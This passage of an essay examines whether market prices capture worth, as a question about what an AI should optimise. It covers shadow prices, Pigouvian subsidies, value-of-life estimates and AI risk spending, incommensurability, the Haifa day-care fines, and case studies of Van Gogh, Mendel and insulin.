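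Suppose a flu jab costs $40 to supply and sells for $40. One more jab spares other people an average of $25 in illness, because the recipient is less likely to infect them. Disposing of the needle costs the town $1. The shadow price is $40 + $25 − $1 = $64.

The town could close the gap with a subsidy of $24, which lowers the price to $16. A woman who values the jab at $20 would have refused it at $40 but now accepts. Her jab is worth $20 to her and $24 to everyone else, so its total value of $44 exceeds its cost. A man who values it at $10 still refuses, and his jab would have been worth only $34 in total, less than its cost. Both people make the right decision, and the town doesn't need to know how much either of them values the jab. It only has to estimate the $24 benefit to everyone else. Corrections like this are called Pigouvian taxes and subsidies, after the British economist Arthur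 Pigou.

The shadow price is a marginal value, so it changes as more people become immune. When nearly everybody in town is immune, one more jab may spare other people only $5 of illness, and the shadow price falls to $44. The right subsidy therefore depends on how many people will accept it, and the town may have to adjust it over time.

Shadow prices also have a history in socialist planning. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. Parson (2020), in *Max*, imagines an AI with unlimited computing power that runs an economy. If it gave orders about quantities, Parson argues, it would face the same bad incentives that hobbled human planners. The most promising version leaves markets in place and adds taxes and subsidies throughout the economy. Fossil fuels might then cost more,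 and nurses and teachers might earn more. (An AI able to do all this might not need market prices in the first place.)

### Valuing things that nobody sells

Somebody still has to estimate the $25 of illness. Economists value things without a price mainly by inferring a value from what people do or by asking them.

Economists usually infer the value of a statistical life from people's behaviour. Suppose that 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 a year for a job that raises their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they receive $10 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average, which implies a value of $10 million per statistical life. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. The figure describes small risks spread over many people,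 and hardly anybody would accept certain death for $10 million. It is also less reliable when workers know little about the risk or have little freedom to take another job.

People's behaviour reveals little about how much they value things they never use. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked American households whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill if it raised their taxes by a stated amount. The median household would have paid about $31, or $2.8 billion nationwide, although most respondents would never see that coast. Economists call surveys like this one, and the one about giving up chatbots for a month, stated preference surveys.

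The answers can be hard to interpret. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. Perhaps people were expressing concern about birds in general, or naming what they would normally give to a good cause. In 1993 a government panel led by Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damage. That seems fair, because the surveys are good evidence that people care about something, though weaker evidence of how much they care.

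Some harms from AI are difficult for both methods. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a loss of privacy is hard to value, that its victims may be hard to identify, and that the harm often stays hidden until somebody misuses the data. Until then, people who don't know about the loss can't put a value on it.

### What a safer AI would be worth

Jones uses the value of a statistical life to ask how much a country should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. The market offers little reward for reducing this risk because such safety is a public good. Yet if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

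In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with varied assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across these runs and was zero in a third of them. All these figures exclude future generations.

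The recommendations seem much too high for the assumptions behind them. Ten years at 15.8% would cost about $134,000 per American and cut risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which understates the cost of spending tenfold. With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

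Other plausible assumptions still justify a lot of spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though the question wasn't about the next ten years. With a 5% risk and everything else unchanged, the formula in consistent units implies spending about 8% of GDP a year. So Jones's general point that correct valuation could justify spending far more than a market would still holds, but it depends heavily on the size of the risk and on how much spending can reduce it.

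### Steering progress in AI

Prices affect which technologies people develop and how much they spend on safety. Korinek gives several reasons why market value tends to outweigh ethical values when the two conflict. People who would never pollute a neighbour's garden care less about harm spread over the whole world. People also disagree about ethics, so those with the fewest scruples take up questionable business. And a price is easier to act on than a mixture of moral considerations.

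One of Korinek's examples is an AI that screens loan applicants. If members of an ethnic group have defaulted more often in the past, the AI may infer ethnicity from other data and charge them more. This can be accurate and profitable, but most people would consider it wrong. A bank can program the AI not to do it, but the bank's managers can then see how much fairness costs, and Korinek worries they will be tempted to save the money.

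Korinek is also concerned about workers whom AI replaces. They lose their wages and also the structure, status and company that a job provides, which nobody can buy separately. He suggests that governments favour technologies that make workers more useful, both in the research they fund and in what they buy. They could also tax or subsidise inventions according to their effect on workers, and tax labour less. One difficulty is that nobody can be sure how an invention will affect jobs before the invention exists.

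*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) presents a later model in which steering is worth more where the social safety net is less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise up to a critical point and then fall. Past that point, governments should rely more on redistribution, and any steering should increasingly aim at human well-being instead of productivity.

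An earlier paper by the same economists, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, describes an ideal economy in which everybody would share the gains from innovation, because people could insure themselves before learning who would win or lose. This resembles Posner's argument about consent in advance, except that people in the ideal economy actually buy the insurance, which workers today can't do.

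### Paying inventors closer to what their work is worth

Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that don't need a profit should pay for much research. He admitted it is hard to know how much they should spend, and thought they could at best estimate future returns from past ones. Economists and governments have since tried or proposed several ways to set the amount.

The oldest method is a prize, with the sum set in advance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The clockmaker John Harrison built a timekeeper that was accurate enough, but the officials in charge kept demanding more tests, and he received his last large payment in 1773, when he was 80. A prize works only if the sponsor can guess what the discovery is worth and be trusted to pay. The sponsor must also be able to describe what it wants, so a prize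 does not encourage discoveries that nobody thought to ask for.

In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy patents at prices based on auctions. Firms bid for a patent, and the government pays the inventor the winning bid times a fixed markup, because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. If the best bid is $100 million and the markup is two, the inventor gets $200 million and anybody may use the invention. In a few randomly chosen cases the winner has to buy the patent, which gives firms a reason to bid only what they think it is worth. The scheme is vulnerable to collusion, since an inventor could pay a firm to bid too much and hope that it never has to buy. A single markup also underpays inventors whose work has unusually large benefits to others, and a basic discovery from which no firm could profit would attract no bids.

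Under an advance purchase commitment, funders promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for an initial share of their supply and at most $3.50 after that. They earned nothing unless countries wanted the vaccine, a condition that discourages companies from making products that meet a specification but aren't useful. The funders still had to choose the price, and they risked overpaying or getting no vaccine if they chose badly. These vaccines were already close to completion, so the case is better evidence that commitments get factories built than that they produce inventions.

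Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, sets a project's funding based on the number and size of its donations. A central fund adds up the square roots of the donations, squares the total, and tops up the donations to that amount. A project receives $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but $100 if one person gives $100.

Donors to a public good ignore everyone else's benefit, and the formula is meant to correct for this. When 100 people give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by about $100, so each person keeps giving until a further $100 for the project is worth only $1 to them. At that point a further dollar of funding is worth one cent to each of them and $1 to all 100 together, which is what it costs. But a donor who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts also gets $10,000 for a project. The method also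 needs a large central fund, and it favours causes whose supporters have money to give.

All four methods depend on somebody recognising the value of the work fairly soon, so none would have done much for a person whose work only later generations came to value.

### Who decides on the corrections?

Critics can object that every correction depends on an ethical judgement that cannot be derived from prices. Korinek agrees that taxes, limits and permits all "require the political choice of what ethical values to assign to externalities". When US agencies use the same value of life for everyone, they have decided that lives count equally, even though rich people would pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk.

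Jones's model shows how much can depend on such a choice. When he also counts one future generation, as large as the present one and with twice as much value per person, the benefit of the first dollar rises from 42 cents to $1.27 in consistent units. This changes the model's recommendation for a country from spending nothing to spending something. We can't learn from market prices whether people who don't exist yet should count. Parson likewise treats the definition of social welfare as an unsolved problem for an AI that runs an economy.

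Defenders can reply that somebody makes these judgements under any system. A government that leaves pollution untaxed treats the harm to its victims as worth nothing. Correcting a price at least turns the judgement into a number that people can challenge. Many prices also need only small corrections.

This is a good defence of correcting prices, but it relies on values that have to come from outside the market. An AI told to use corrected prices would be applying somebody's ethical views. The share of the total value that the price captures also varies a lot. The price accounts for $40 of the $64 in the flu example, but less than 1% of the estimated benefit of Covid vaccines.

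### Should growth be the goal at all?

A more radical criticism is that better prices would still serve the wrong goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that people can't align AI with human values while the economy that produces it pursues endless growth. In their view, developing very capable AI in such an economy means training it to pursue growth too, perhaps at humanity's expense. They add that more efficient technology often leads people to produce and consume more, so efficiency alone won't protect the environment.

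They propose "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum needs and staying within several limits at once, without pushing any one goal to the extreme. Their model is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks what people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks the planet's environmental limits. They also want caps on resource use, which for AI could mean limits on computing or on data centres' energy use.

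Much of this is compatible with correcting prices. Few welfare economists want to maximise GDP, and O'Neill and colleagues recommend Pigouvian taxes so that resource-intensive uses of AI go ahead only when their benefits are large enough. Even a cap produces a price if firms can trade permits under it. A cap may work better than a tax when damage rises sharply beyond some point and nobody knows how firms would respond to the tax. The argument that a growing economy leads to an AI that pursues growth is weak, since companies in growing economies also train AI to play chess and predict the shapes of proteins.

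Satisficing also gives little guidance when a choice helps with one threshold and hurts with another. O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the Doughnut with a hypothetical future in which AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality, and reduces nutrient pollution but increases water use. Anyone deciding whether to accept that future has to weigh these effects, and the weights would function much like shadow prices.

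The remaining disagreement is about whether one good can always make up for the loss of another. If everything has a shadow price, a large enough gain in income could justify any loss of water or social cohesion. O'Neill and colleagues deny this because they regard the thresholds as "non-substitutable", so more accurate shadow prices wouldn't change their minds.

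## The case that some worth cannot be expressed as a price

O'Neill and colleagues refuse to trade away basic needs and environmental limits. Other critics of pricing are more concerned about knowledge, art and friendship. These critics might tell an AI to promote contributions to civilization instead of money. A contribution here is the difference a work or discovery makes over time to human knowledge, culture and welfare. This instruction can mean two different things, and a better price could capture only one of them.

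### Benefit, or worth beyond benefit

On what could be called the benefit reading, a discovery contributes to civilization by making people's lives better, perhaps centuries later, so soap and sewers count for a great deal. Market prices leave out most of these benefits, but a shadow price could in principle include them all if somebody knew what every future beneficiary would pay.

On the perfectionist reading, knowledge and beauty also have worth beyond anyone's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* separates what is good *for* a person from what is simply good, or "good simpliciter". The philosopher G. E. Moore illustrated the second idea in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with two imaginary worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world exist.

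Moore's argument that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one, even if nobody ever sees either, isn't very convincing, because readers have to picture both worlds to compare them and can't easily ignore their own reactions. Moore also gave unseen beauty little weight. Later in *Principia Ethica* he wrote that the most valuable things by far are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects, and by 1912 he thought that nothing was good in itself unless it involved consciousness.

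In *Perfectionism* (1993), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that a good human life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as those for understanding and for achieving difficult aims, whether or not the person enjoys it. In his view, knowledge is worth more when it explains more. A law of physics that accounts for thousands of facts is better to know than a stranger's phone number, though somebody might pay more for the phone number. Many philosophers agree that pleasure isn't the only thing worth having for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces William Frankena's list of such things, which includes knowledge, beauty and friendship as well as pleasure.

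The two readings can favor different projects. Suppose an AI can fund one of two projects. One is a pill that ends mild headaches ten minutes sooner, which is worth $1 to each of 50 million people. The other is the decipherment of an ancient script, which is worth $1,000 to each of 5,000 enthusiasts and will never have a practical use. On the benefit reading, the pill is better, because its total value is $50 million and the decipherment's is $5 million. On the perfectionist reading, the decipherment might be better, because understanding a lost culture has worth that people's willingness to pay doesn't include, however carefully they are surveyed.

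But perfectionism alone doesn't show that this worth has no price. A committee of perfectionists could decide that the decipherment deserves an extra $60 million and add that to its shadow price. The figure would still be a price, even though it came from the committee's philosophy instead of from buyers. Critics of pricing need further arguments to show that something is wrong with it.

### Where wants come from

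Frank Knight, an American economist who later taught several leaders of the Chicago school, questioned whether satisfying people's wants is a good standard. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922), he cited the economist J. M. Clark's observation that one department of a business may create the desires that its other departments satisfy. Knight valued markets, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Knight, Frank H. (1885-1972)*, he was highly critical of the "apologetic economics" of his day.

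In *The Ethics of Competition* (1923), Knight concluded that an economy partly forms the wants it satisfies, so people can't judge it only by how well it satisfies them. They also have to consider which wants it encourages and what sort of people it produces. He compared business to a game that people win through ability, effort and luck. He thought competition was an efficient way to get things done, but that its efficiency was no guide to which things are worth doing.

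Suppose people in one town grow up loving choral singing, and people in another grow up loving slot machines. In both towns, each adult would pay $50 a month for the local pastime, which costs $10 to provide. Total surplus is $40 per person in each town, so by that measure they do equally well. If slot machines become a dollar cheaper to run, the gambling town has a higher surplus. Anyone who thinks the singers live better has to appeal to something besides willingness to pay.

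Hayek answered a similar argument by John Kenneth Galbraith in 1961. He pointed out that people learn nearly all their wants beyond the most basic from others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make novels unimportant. Hayek was right that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from, but this doesn't refute Knight's main point. If each of two societies would produce people who are content with it, we can't tell from their contentment which society is better. This matters a lot for an AI that helps educate a generation of children, even though it hardly matters for a choice between two restaurants.

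### Using, respecting and loving

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to prices for another reason. She argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use a hammer, appreciate a painting, respect a colleague and love a child. *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (Anderson, 1990) discusses how markets tend to take over goods that people used to provide in other ways. She developed a full theory in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). *Friendship and Commercial Societies* (Badhwar, 2007) quotes her description of use as "a lower, impersonal, and exclusive mode of valuation". Someone who values a thing only for its use is willing to trade it for anything else at some price.

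Anderson lists five norms that govern markets, which the course handout Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets* summarises. Badhwar illustrates them with the purchase of a $2 hot dog:

- The sale is impersonal, since buyer and vendor needn't know anything about each other.
- It is egoistic, since each looks after their own interests.
- The good is exclusive, since the buyer alone gets to eat it.
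- The vendor responds to what the buyer wants without asking whether it is good for them.
- An unhappy customer goes elsewhere instead of arguing about how to run the cart, which Anderson calls "exit" rather than "voice".

Market norms suit the sale of hot dogs, but they suit medicine less well, because a doctor who followed them would sell unnecessary procedures to anyone who could afford them. Anderson also thinks citizens should decide together how to run schools and parks.

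Friendship fits the norms worst of all. *Value and Friendship* (2014), an article by Hurka, discusses T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who betrays a friend in order to make several new ones. Nobody would say that this showed how much he valued friendship. An AI that tried to maximize the number of friendships would recommend the betrayal. Hurka thinks a theory about promoting good things can avoid this result, for example by giving each person special reason to care about their own friends. That may be right, but such a theory no longer gives everyone the same total to increase, as a sum of money would.

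Badhwar argues that Anderson exaggerates the contrast. Trade and friendship are both voluntary and reciprocal, and art and marriage have a commercial side without being mere commodities. She also objects that Anderson gives little evidence that buying and selling in one part of life changes how people value things elsewhere. As counterevidence, she cites the rise in US charitable giving from $7.7 billion in 1955 to $260 billion in 2005. Much of that increase is due to inflation and economic growth, and giving stayed at roughly 2% of GDP, but that share would probably have fallen if markets had been driving out generosity.

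Anderson's claim that people value things in different ways doesn't depend on that forecast. But it leaves open whether a price could summarise those valuations, since people may be able to say what they would give up for a painting they love as well as for a hammer they use.

### The small improvement argument

Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no common scale can measure both. The usual argument that such goods exist, which Joseph Raz made well known in the 1980s, starts from a hard choice, such as whether to become a violinist or a marine biologist.

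1. After careful thought, she judges that neither career would be better than the other.
2. The orchestra then offers her an extra $500 a year. The violin career with the $500 is clearly better than the same career without it.
3. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the $500 would now make the violin career better than biology, just as a gram tips a balanced pair of scales.
4. But Nora still doesn't think the violin career is better than biology. So the two careers were not equal.

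Nora judges that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good. No single scale can represent this, because the number it assigns to the violin career, *v*(violin), must be greater than, less than or equal to *v*(biology), and Nora has rejected all three. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

The obvious objection is that Nora may not know which career is better. Someone looking at two large jars of coins may not be able to tell which holds more, and adding one coin to a jar won't help. Yet one jar does hold more, or they hold the same number. Defenders of the argument answer that Nora could know every relevant fact about both lives and still have no ranking, whereas counting the coins would settle the question. It is hard to prove that she isn't missing something, so the argument doesn't establish that no scale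 exists. But it does show that careful human judgement often doesn't give an exact exchange rate, and an AI would have to get its exchange rates from human judgement.

An AI that ranks everything on one scale has to rank a new symphony against a new clinic. If it puts them almost level, a one-dollar change in the cost of either could reverse its choice, although no thoughtful person would say that the dollar settled the matter. The AI would also have no reason to tell its users that this was a special kind of close call, because its scale cannot represent one.

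An alternative is to give the AI a range of prices. Suppose it treats a historical archive as worth between $1 million and $3 million. It would pay $500,000 to save the archive and would refuse to pay $4 million. If the cost were $2 million, it would report that neither option is better and leave the choice to people.

An AI that values the archive at a range of prices could lose money through trades that its range permits. It might sell the archive for $1.5 million and later buy it back for $2.5 million, leaving it with the same archive and $1 million less. To avoid this, the AI has to remember its past choices and refuse later trades that would leave it worse off than where it began. This adds real complexity, but it is possible.

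### Goods that payment spoils

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, makes a more practical case in *Against Money Maximalism*. He points out that it would be absurd for a lonely person to pay friends to come along to a film or a restaurant. As a result, nobody can earn money by providing many of the experiences that people value most, and markets produce careers and media instead.

Demski also argues against treating money as the only thing of value. If it were, every trade would be zero-sum, because the buyer loses exactly as much money as the seller gains. Trade makes sense only because people want something other than money. He distinguishes an investor, who spends money to get more of it, from a collector, who spends it on stamps, travel or charity, and he rejects the view that the collector's money is wasted.

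Demski himself says that none of this is an argument against markets as such. It is also a stronger argument against GDP and profit than against total surplus, which could include the value of an evening with friends if somebody could measure it. The custom against paying for company makes that value hard to measure, but that isn't the only problem. If a person comes along for the fee, the money buys paid companionship rather than friendship.

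Presents raise a similar problem. The economist Joel Waldfogel, whom Boston Review quotes, calculated that holiday gifts produce about 20% less value than recipients would get by spending the same money themselves, which would imply that most people should give cash. But his original survey, in 1993, asked students to value their presents without counting sentimental value, which is much of the reason for giving a present. The 20% is therefore a fair estimate of how badly people guess what others would buy, but it leaves out much of what giving is worth.

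Some critics also argue that market reasoning damages other values when it spreads. Qizilbash (2019) finds versions of this "corruption" argument in Anderson and the political philosopher Michael Sandel. Unlike the claims about friendship, this argument is partly a prediction about behaviour, which researchers can test.

### The day-care fines

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known test, which took place in 1998 in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and examined whether a fine would discourage parents from collecting their children late. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents hadn't come. For four weeks, the researchers only recorded late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four charged nothing.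 After twelve weeks, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept recording for another four weeks.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. This poses a difficulty for the corrected prices described in the previous section, because a Pigouvian tax on lateness is supposed to reduce it.

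Gneezy and Rustichini offered two kinds of explanation and couldn't decide between them. One is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy. The other is that the contract hadn't specified what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. From the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect, which was a bargain when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The second explanation doesn't require any change in parents' morals, so only the first supports the idea that payment spoils a good.

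Another experiment by the same economists fits that explanation better. They paid students 60 shekels to take a 50-question intelligence test. Students promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than students offered nothing extra.

The day-care result became famous, and the Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein looked into how the data had been collected. In remarks that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, responded with a new study of ten centres over 18 weeks and made it possible for Rubinstein to call the managers. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The largest increases came from families who had often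 been late before the fine.

Other researchers have found the opposite. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced fines at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained that lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. The study had no comparison group, and the scheme differed from the day-care fines in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. In 2020, researchers in North America described the day-care case to people in an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it ended. The survey also found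 very little sign that fines displaced social motives, though what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what parents did.

Evidence from other areas is mixed too. Deschamps and Pénin describe early studies in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood that students offered to give, while larger payments increased it again. They also cite a study by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, in which Swiss citizens' support for a nearby nuclear waste site fell from about 51% to 25% when the researchers mentioned compensation. But later field studies mostly found that gift cards and similar rewards increased blood donation. Small payments can evidently displace other motives, especially a sense of duty, but not reliably enough to justify a general rule against paying for things. An AI that sets corrected prices would need to test whether each new charge changes behaviour in the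 expected direction.

### Every budget makes a trade

The most important reply to these arguments is that people have to choose anyway. The economist Benjamin M. Anderson Jr. wrote in *Social Value* (1911) that when people choose between works of art, institutions or courses of action, "we price them in terms of each other". Suppose a city can spend $5 million either to keep its museum open or to rebuild a dangerous junction and save one life. If it keeps the museum open without naming a price, it has still decided that the museum matters more than rebuilding the junction, but the decision is hidden, as it is when pollution goes untaxed.

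Hidden prices can do serious harm. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 measures that could save lives in the United States and estimated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Someone who says life is beyond price should still want to save more lives for the same money.

Pluralists, who think there are several basic kinds of value, can accept all of this and still deny that a choice reveals a price. If Nora becomes a violinist, an economist can infer that she gave up a career in biology, but not that she had an exchange rate between the two beforehand or that she would choose the same way again. A price worked out after the decision describes it but can't have guided it. The example of the 60,000 lives doesn't count against this view either, because it compared lives with other lives.

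Raz adds that refusing certain trades is part of some relationships. Many people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, yet would accept a job that kept them away for as long. These choices would be inconsistent if they only revealed the price of a month together. Raz explains that being someone's partner partly consists in not treating their company as something to sell, which is compatible with sometimes having to work elsewhere.

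Pluralists also have an answer about public budgets. In *The Social Costs of Price*, Pistor (2024) complains that governments use price tags to turn political struggles over "inherently incommensurate objectives" into a simple spreadsheet. The assumptions analysts make when constructing the prices then replace political debate. Her example of Boeing is less persuasive. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a shareholder lawsuit revealed that the board had committees for audits and pay but none for product safety. This was a terrible failure, but the crashes also cost shareholders a lot of money, so a board that measured its financial risks properly would have had reason to watch safety too.

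The reply about budgets is therefore strongest when the goods are of one kind, such as lives, and weaker when they are as different as a museum and a road junction. Even then, pluralists still need to give an AI ranges of value narrow enough to settle most cases. A city council can vote on the museum without agreeing on its price, but an AI that makes thousands of small decisions a day can't ask for a vote on each one. If it valued the archive at anything from nothing to $1 billion, it would have to refer almost every decision about it to somebody else.

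## What underpaid artists and scientists show about prices

A more familiar argument against prices relies on examples instead of a theory of value. Van Gogh could hardly sell a painting, botanists ignored Mendel's work on heredity, and the discoverers of insulin gave up their patent for a dollar. Critics conclude that price doesn't track worth, because people paid so little for some of the most valuable work ever done, and that an AI that pursued money would neglect such work.

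The examples are real, but the argument tends to merge five different quantities. Suppose a songwriter sells a song outright for $500.

- The maker's pay is $500.
- The later price of the object is what a collector gives for the handwritten manuscript once the song is famous, say $2 million.
- Revenue from all copies is what recordings and concerts bring in, say $30 million.
- Total surplus is $90 million, if listeners would have paid up to $100 million and production cost $10 million.
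- The difference the song made is how much better off people are than they would have been without it. If most listeners would have enjoyed some other song almost as much, this may be only $5 million.

The songwriter seems badly cheated if we compare the $500 with $90 million, and less so if we compare it with $5 million. Here are rough answers for five well-known cases:

| | Maker's pay | Later price of the object | Revenue from copies | Total surplus | Difference made |
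| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Gogh | A few sales and an allowance from his brother | $190.4 million for one painting | Books, prints and museum tickets, none of it his | Large | Large, unless other art would have pleased people as much |
| Mendel | Nothing for the discovery | Not applicable | None | Very large, through genetics | Perhaps small |
| Insulin | $1 for the patent, plus salaries and prizes | Not applicable | $19.9 billion in 2020, for three companies | Millions of lives | Probably an earlier start by some years |
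| World Wide Web | A salary, and later prizes | $5.4 million for a digital token of the code | None from the original software | Very large | An earlier and more open network |
| Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps a share of $1 million | Not applicable | None | Unknown so far | Depends on how soon others would have proved it |

### Van Gogh's price came late

Vincent van Gogh sold only a handful of his nearly one thousand paintings in his lifetime. According to legend he sold just one, *The Red Vineyard*, which the Belgian painter Anna Boch bought for 400 francs in March 1890. The Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam can't give an exact number but says he sold "more than a couple". The Art Newspaper (2022) lists several other probable sales, including a self-portrait that went to two London dealers, a portrait for 20 francs, and six landscapes for a retired goldsmith whose 25 guilders hardly covered the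 paint.

Van Gogh wasn't destitute. The editors of the Van Gogh Letters estimate that he received about 17,500 francs over ten years, nearly all of it from his brother Theo, an art dealer. In Arles in 1888 he had between 220 and 260 francs a month, while his friend Joseph Roulin, a postman, fed a family of five on 135. He ran short because he spent so much on paint, canvas and models.

Prices for Van Gogh's paintings rose soon after he killed himself in July 1890, at 37. Bailey (2022), in *What were the first 12 Van Gogh paintings ever sold?*, found that eleven paintings sold in 1891 for roughly 400 francs each. The critic Octave Mirbeau paid 300 francs for *Three Sunflowers*, and by 1912 it was worth 50,000, a gain of about 28% a year. Buyers don't normally earn that much for waiting, so the market underrated the painting in 1891 but corrected much of the error within about twenty years.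 According to The Art Newspaper, Van Gogh would probably have become a successful artist if he had lived into the new century.

In November 2026 van Gogh's *Blossoming Chestnut Trees* sold for $190.4 million, a record for his work. The money went to a family that had owned the painting since 1975 and had reached an undisclosed settlement with the heirs of its owners in Nazi-era Germany, according to ABC News' *A van Gogh with a complex past sells for a record* (2026). The price shows what a few very rich bidders would pay for a unique object, but it shows much less about how good the picture is. Bailey (2026), in *Van Gogh's record-breaking 'Blossoming Chestnut Trees'*, calls it a fine landscape "although not among his very best". More than two million people visit the Van Gogh Museum each year, according to Dawn's *Discovering Van Gogh*, but their enjoyment did not directly affect the bidding.

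A price can also be low just because the benefits are far away, so the contrast between 400 francs and $190.4 million proves less than it seems to. The Conversation puts 400 francs at about $2,000 in today's money. That sum, invested in 1890, would have to grow by about 9% a year above inflation to reach $190.4 million in 2026. A buyer in 1890 who foresaw the auction and insisted on that return would have been right to pay no more than 400 francs for the canvas.

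### Nobody offered Mendel a price

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, spent eight years crossing pea plants. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds. In the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. He inferred that each plant carries two hereditary factors for a trait and passes on one of them. He published this in 1866 and sent copies to leading botanists, who saw almost no significance in it. He died in 1884. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar ratios from their own experiments, and biologists took up his paper.

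Mendel's work had no market price, because nobody can charge for the use of a ratio. But if "price" means the value that people put on the work at the time, his is the clearest of the five cases of a wrong price. The people best placed to judge his paper had it and missed its importance, so more money would have helped only if somebody had known where to spend it.

The neglect also limited the difference Mendel made. Hardly anyone used his results for 34 years, and by then others were rediscovering them. If he had never lived, genetics might have started at almost the same time. (Historians disagree, since some suspect that de Vries understood his own ratios only after reading Mendel.) So the case is better evidence of a lost opportunity than of a huge unpaid contribution.

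### The insulin patent was cheap on purpose

Before 1922, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two of diagnosis. In January 1922, doctors in Toronto injected a dying boy, Leonard Thompson, with a purified extract of ox pancreas, and he recovered. The discoverers wanted to patent the extract so that nobody else could. In an April 1922 letter, which appears in the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, they wrote that if the university held the patent, anyone could prepare the extract but "no one could secure a profitable monopoly".

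In *Assignment to the Governors of the University of Toronto*, Banting, Best and Collip (1923) signed over the insulin patent for one dollar. Beran, Gale and Yudkin (2022), however, name only Charles Best and James Collip in *The insulin market reaches 100*, at a dollar each. Cassier and Sinding (2008) explain in *Patenting in the public interest* that Frederick Banting, a surgeon, at first kept his name off the applications because of medical ethics, which is probably why the accounts differ. He later added it because an American patent that left out a main inventor might have been invalid.

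The university licensed several manufacturers and charged them a 5% royalty, which paid for research. By the 1930s Eli Lilly was selling insulin at 3.5% of its original price. Beran and colleagues calculate that a year's supply of human insulin should now cost less than $71, including a 30% profit. If a statistical life is worth $10 million and covers 40 remaining years, each year is worth about $250,000, so at that price patients would keep nearly all of the benefit. The price is low because insulin is cheap to make and the discoverers chose not to charge for the idea. The case therefore shows only that buyers received the surplus, not that the market misjudged insulin's value or recognized it late.

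Later insulin prices are better evidence against using revenue as a measure. In the United States, a vial of Humalog, a modified insulin, cost $21 in 1999 and $322 in 2019, but the drug had not become fifteen times as useful. Much of the extra money went to middlemen.

### The Web had to be free

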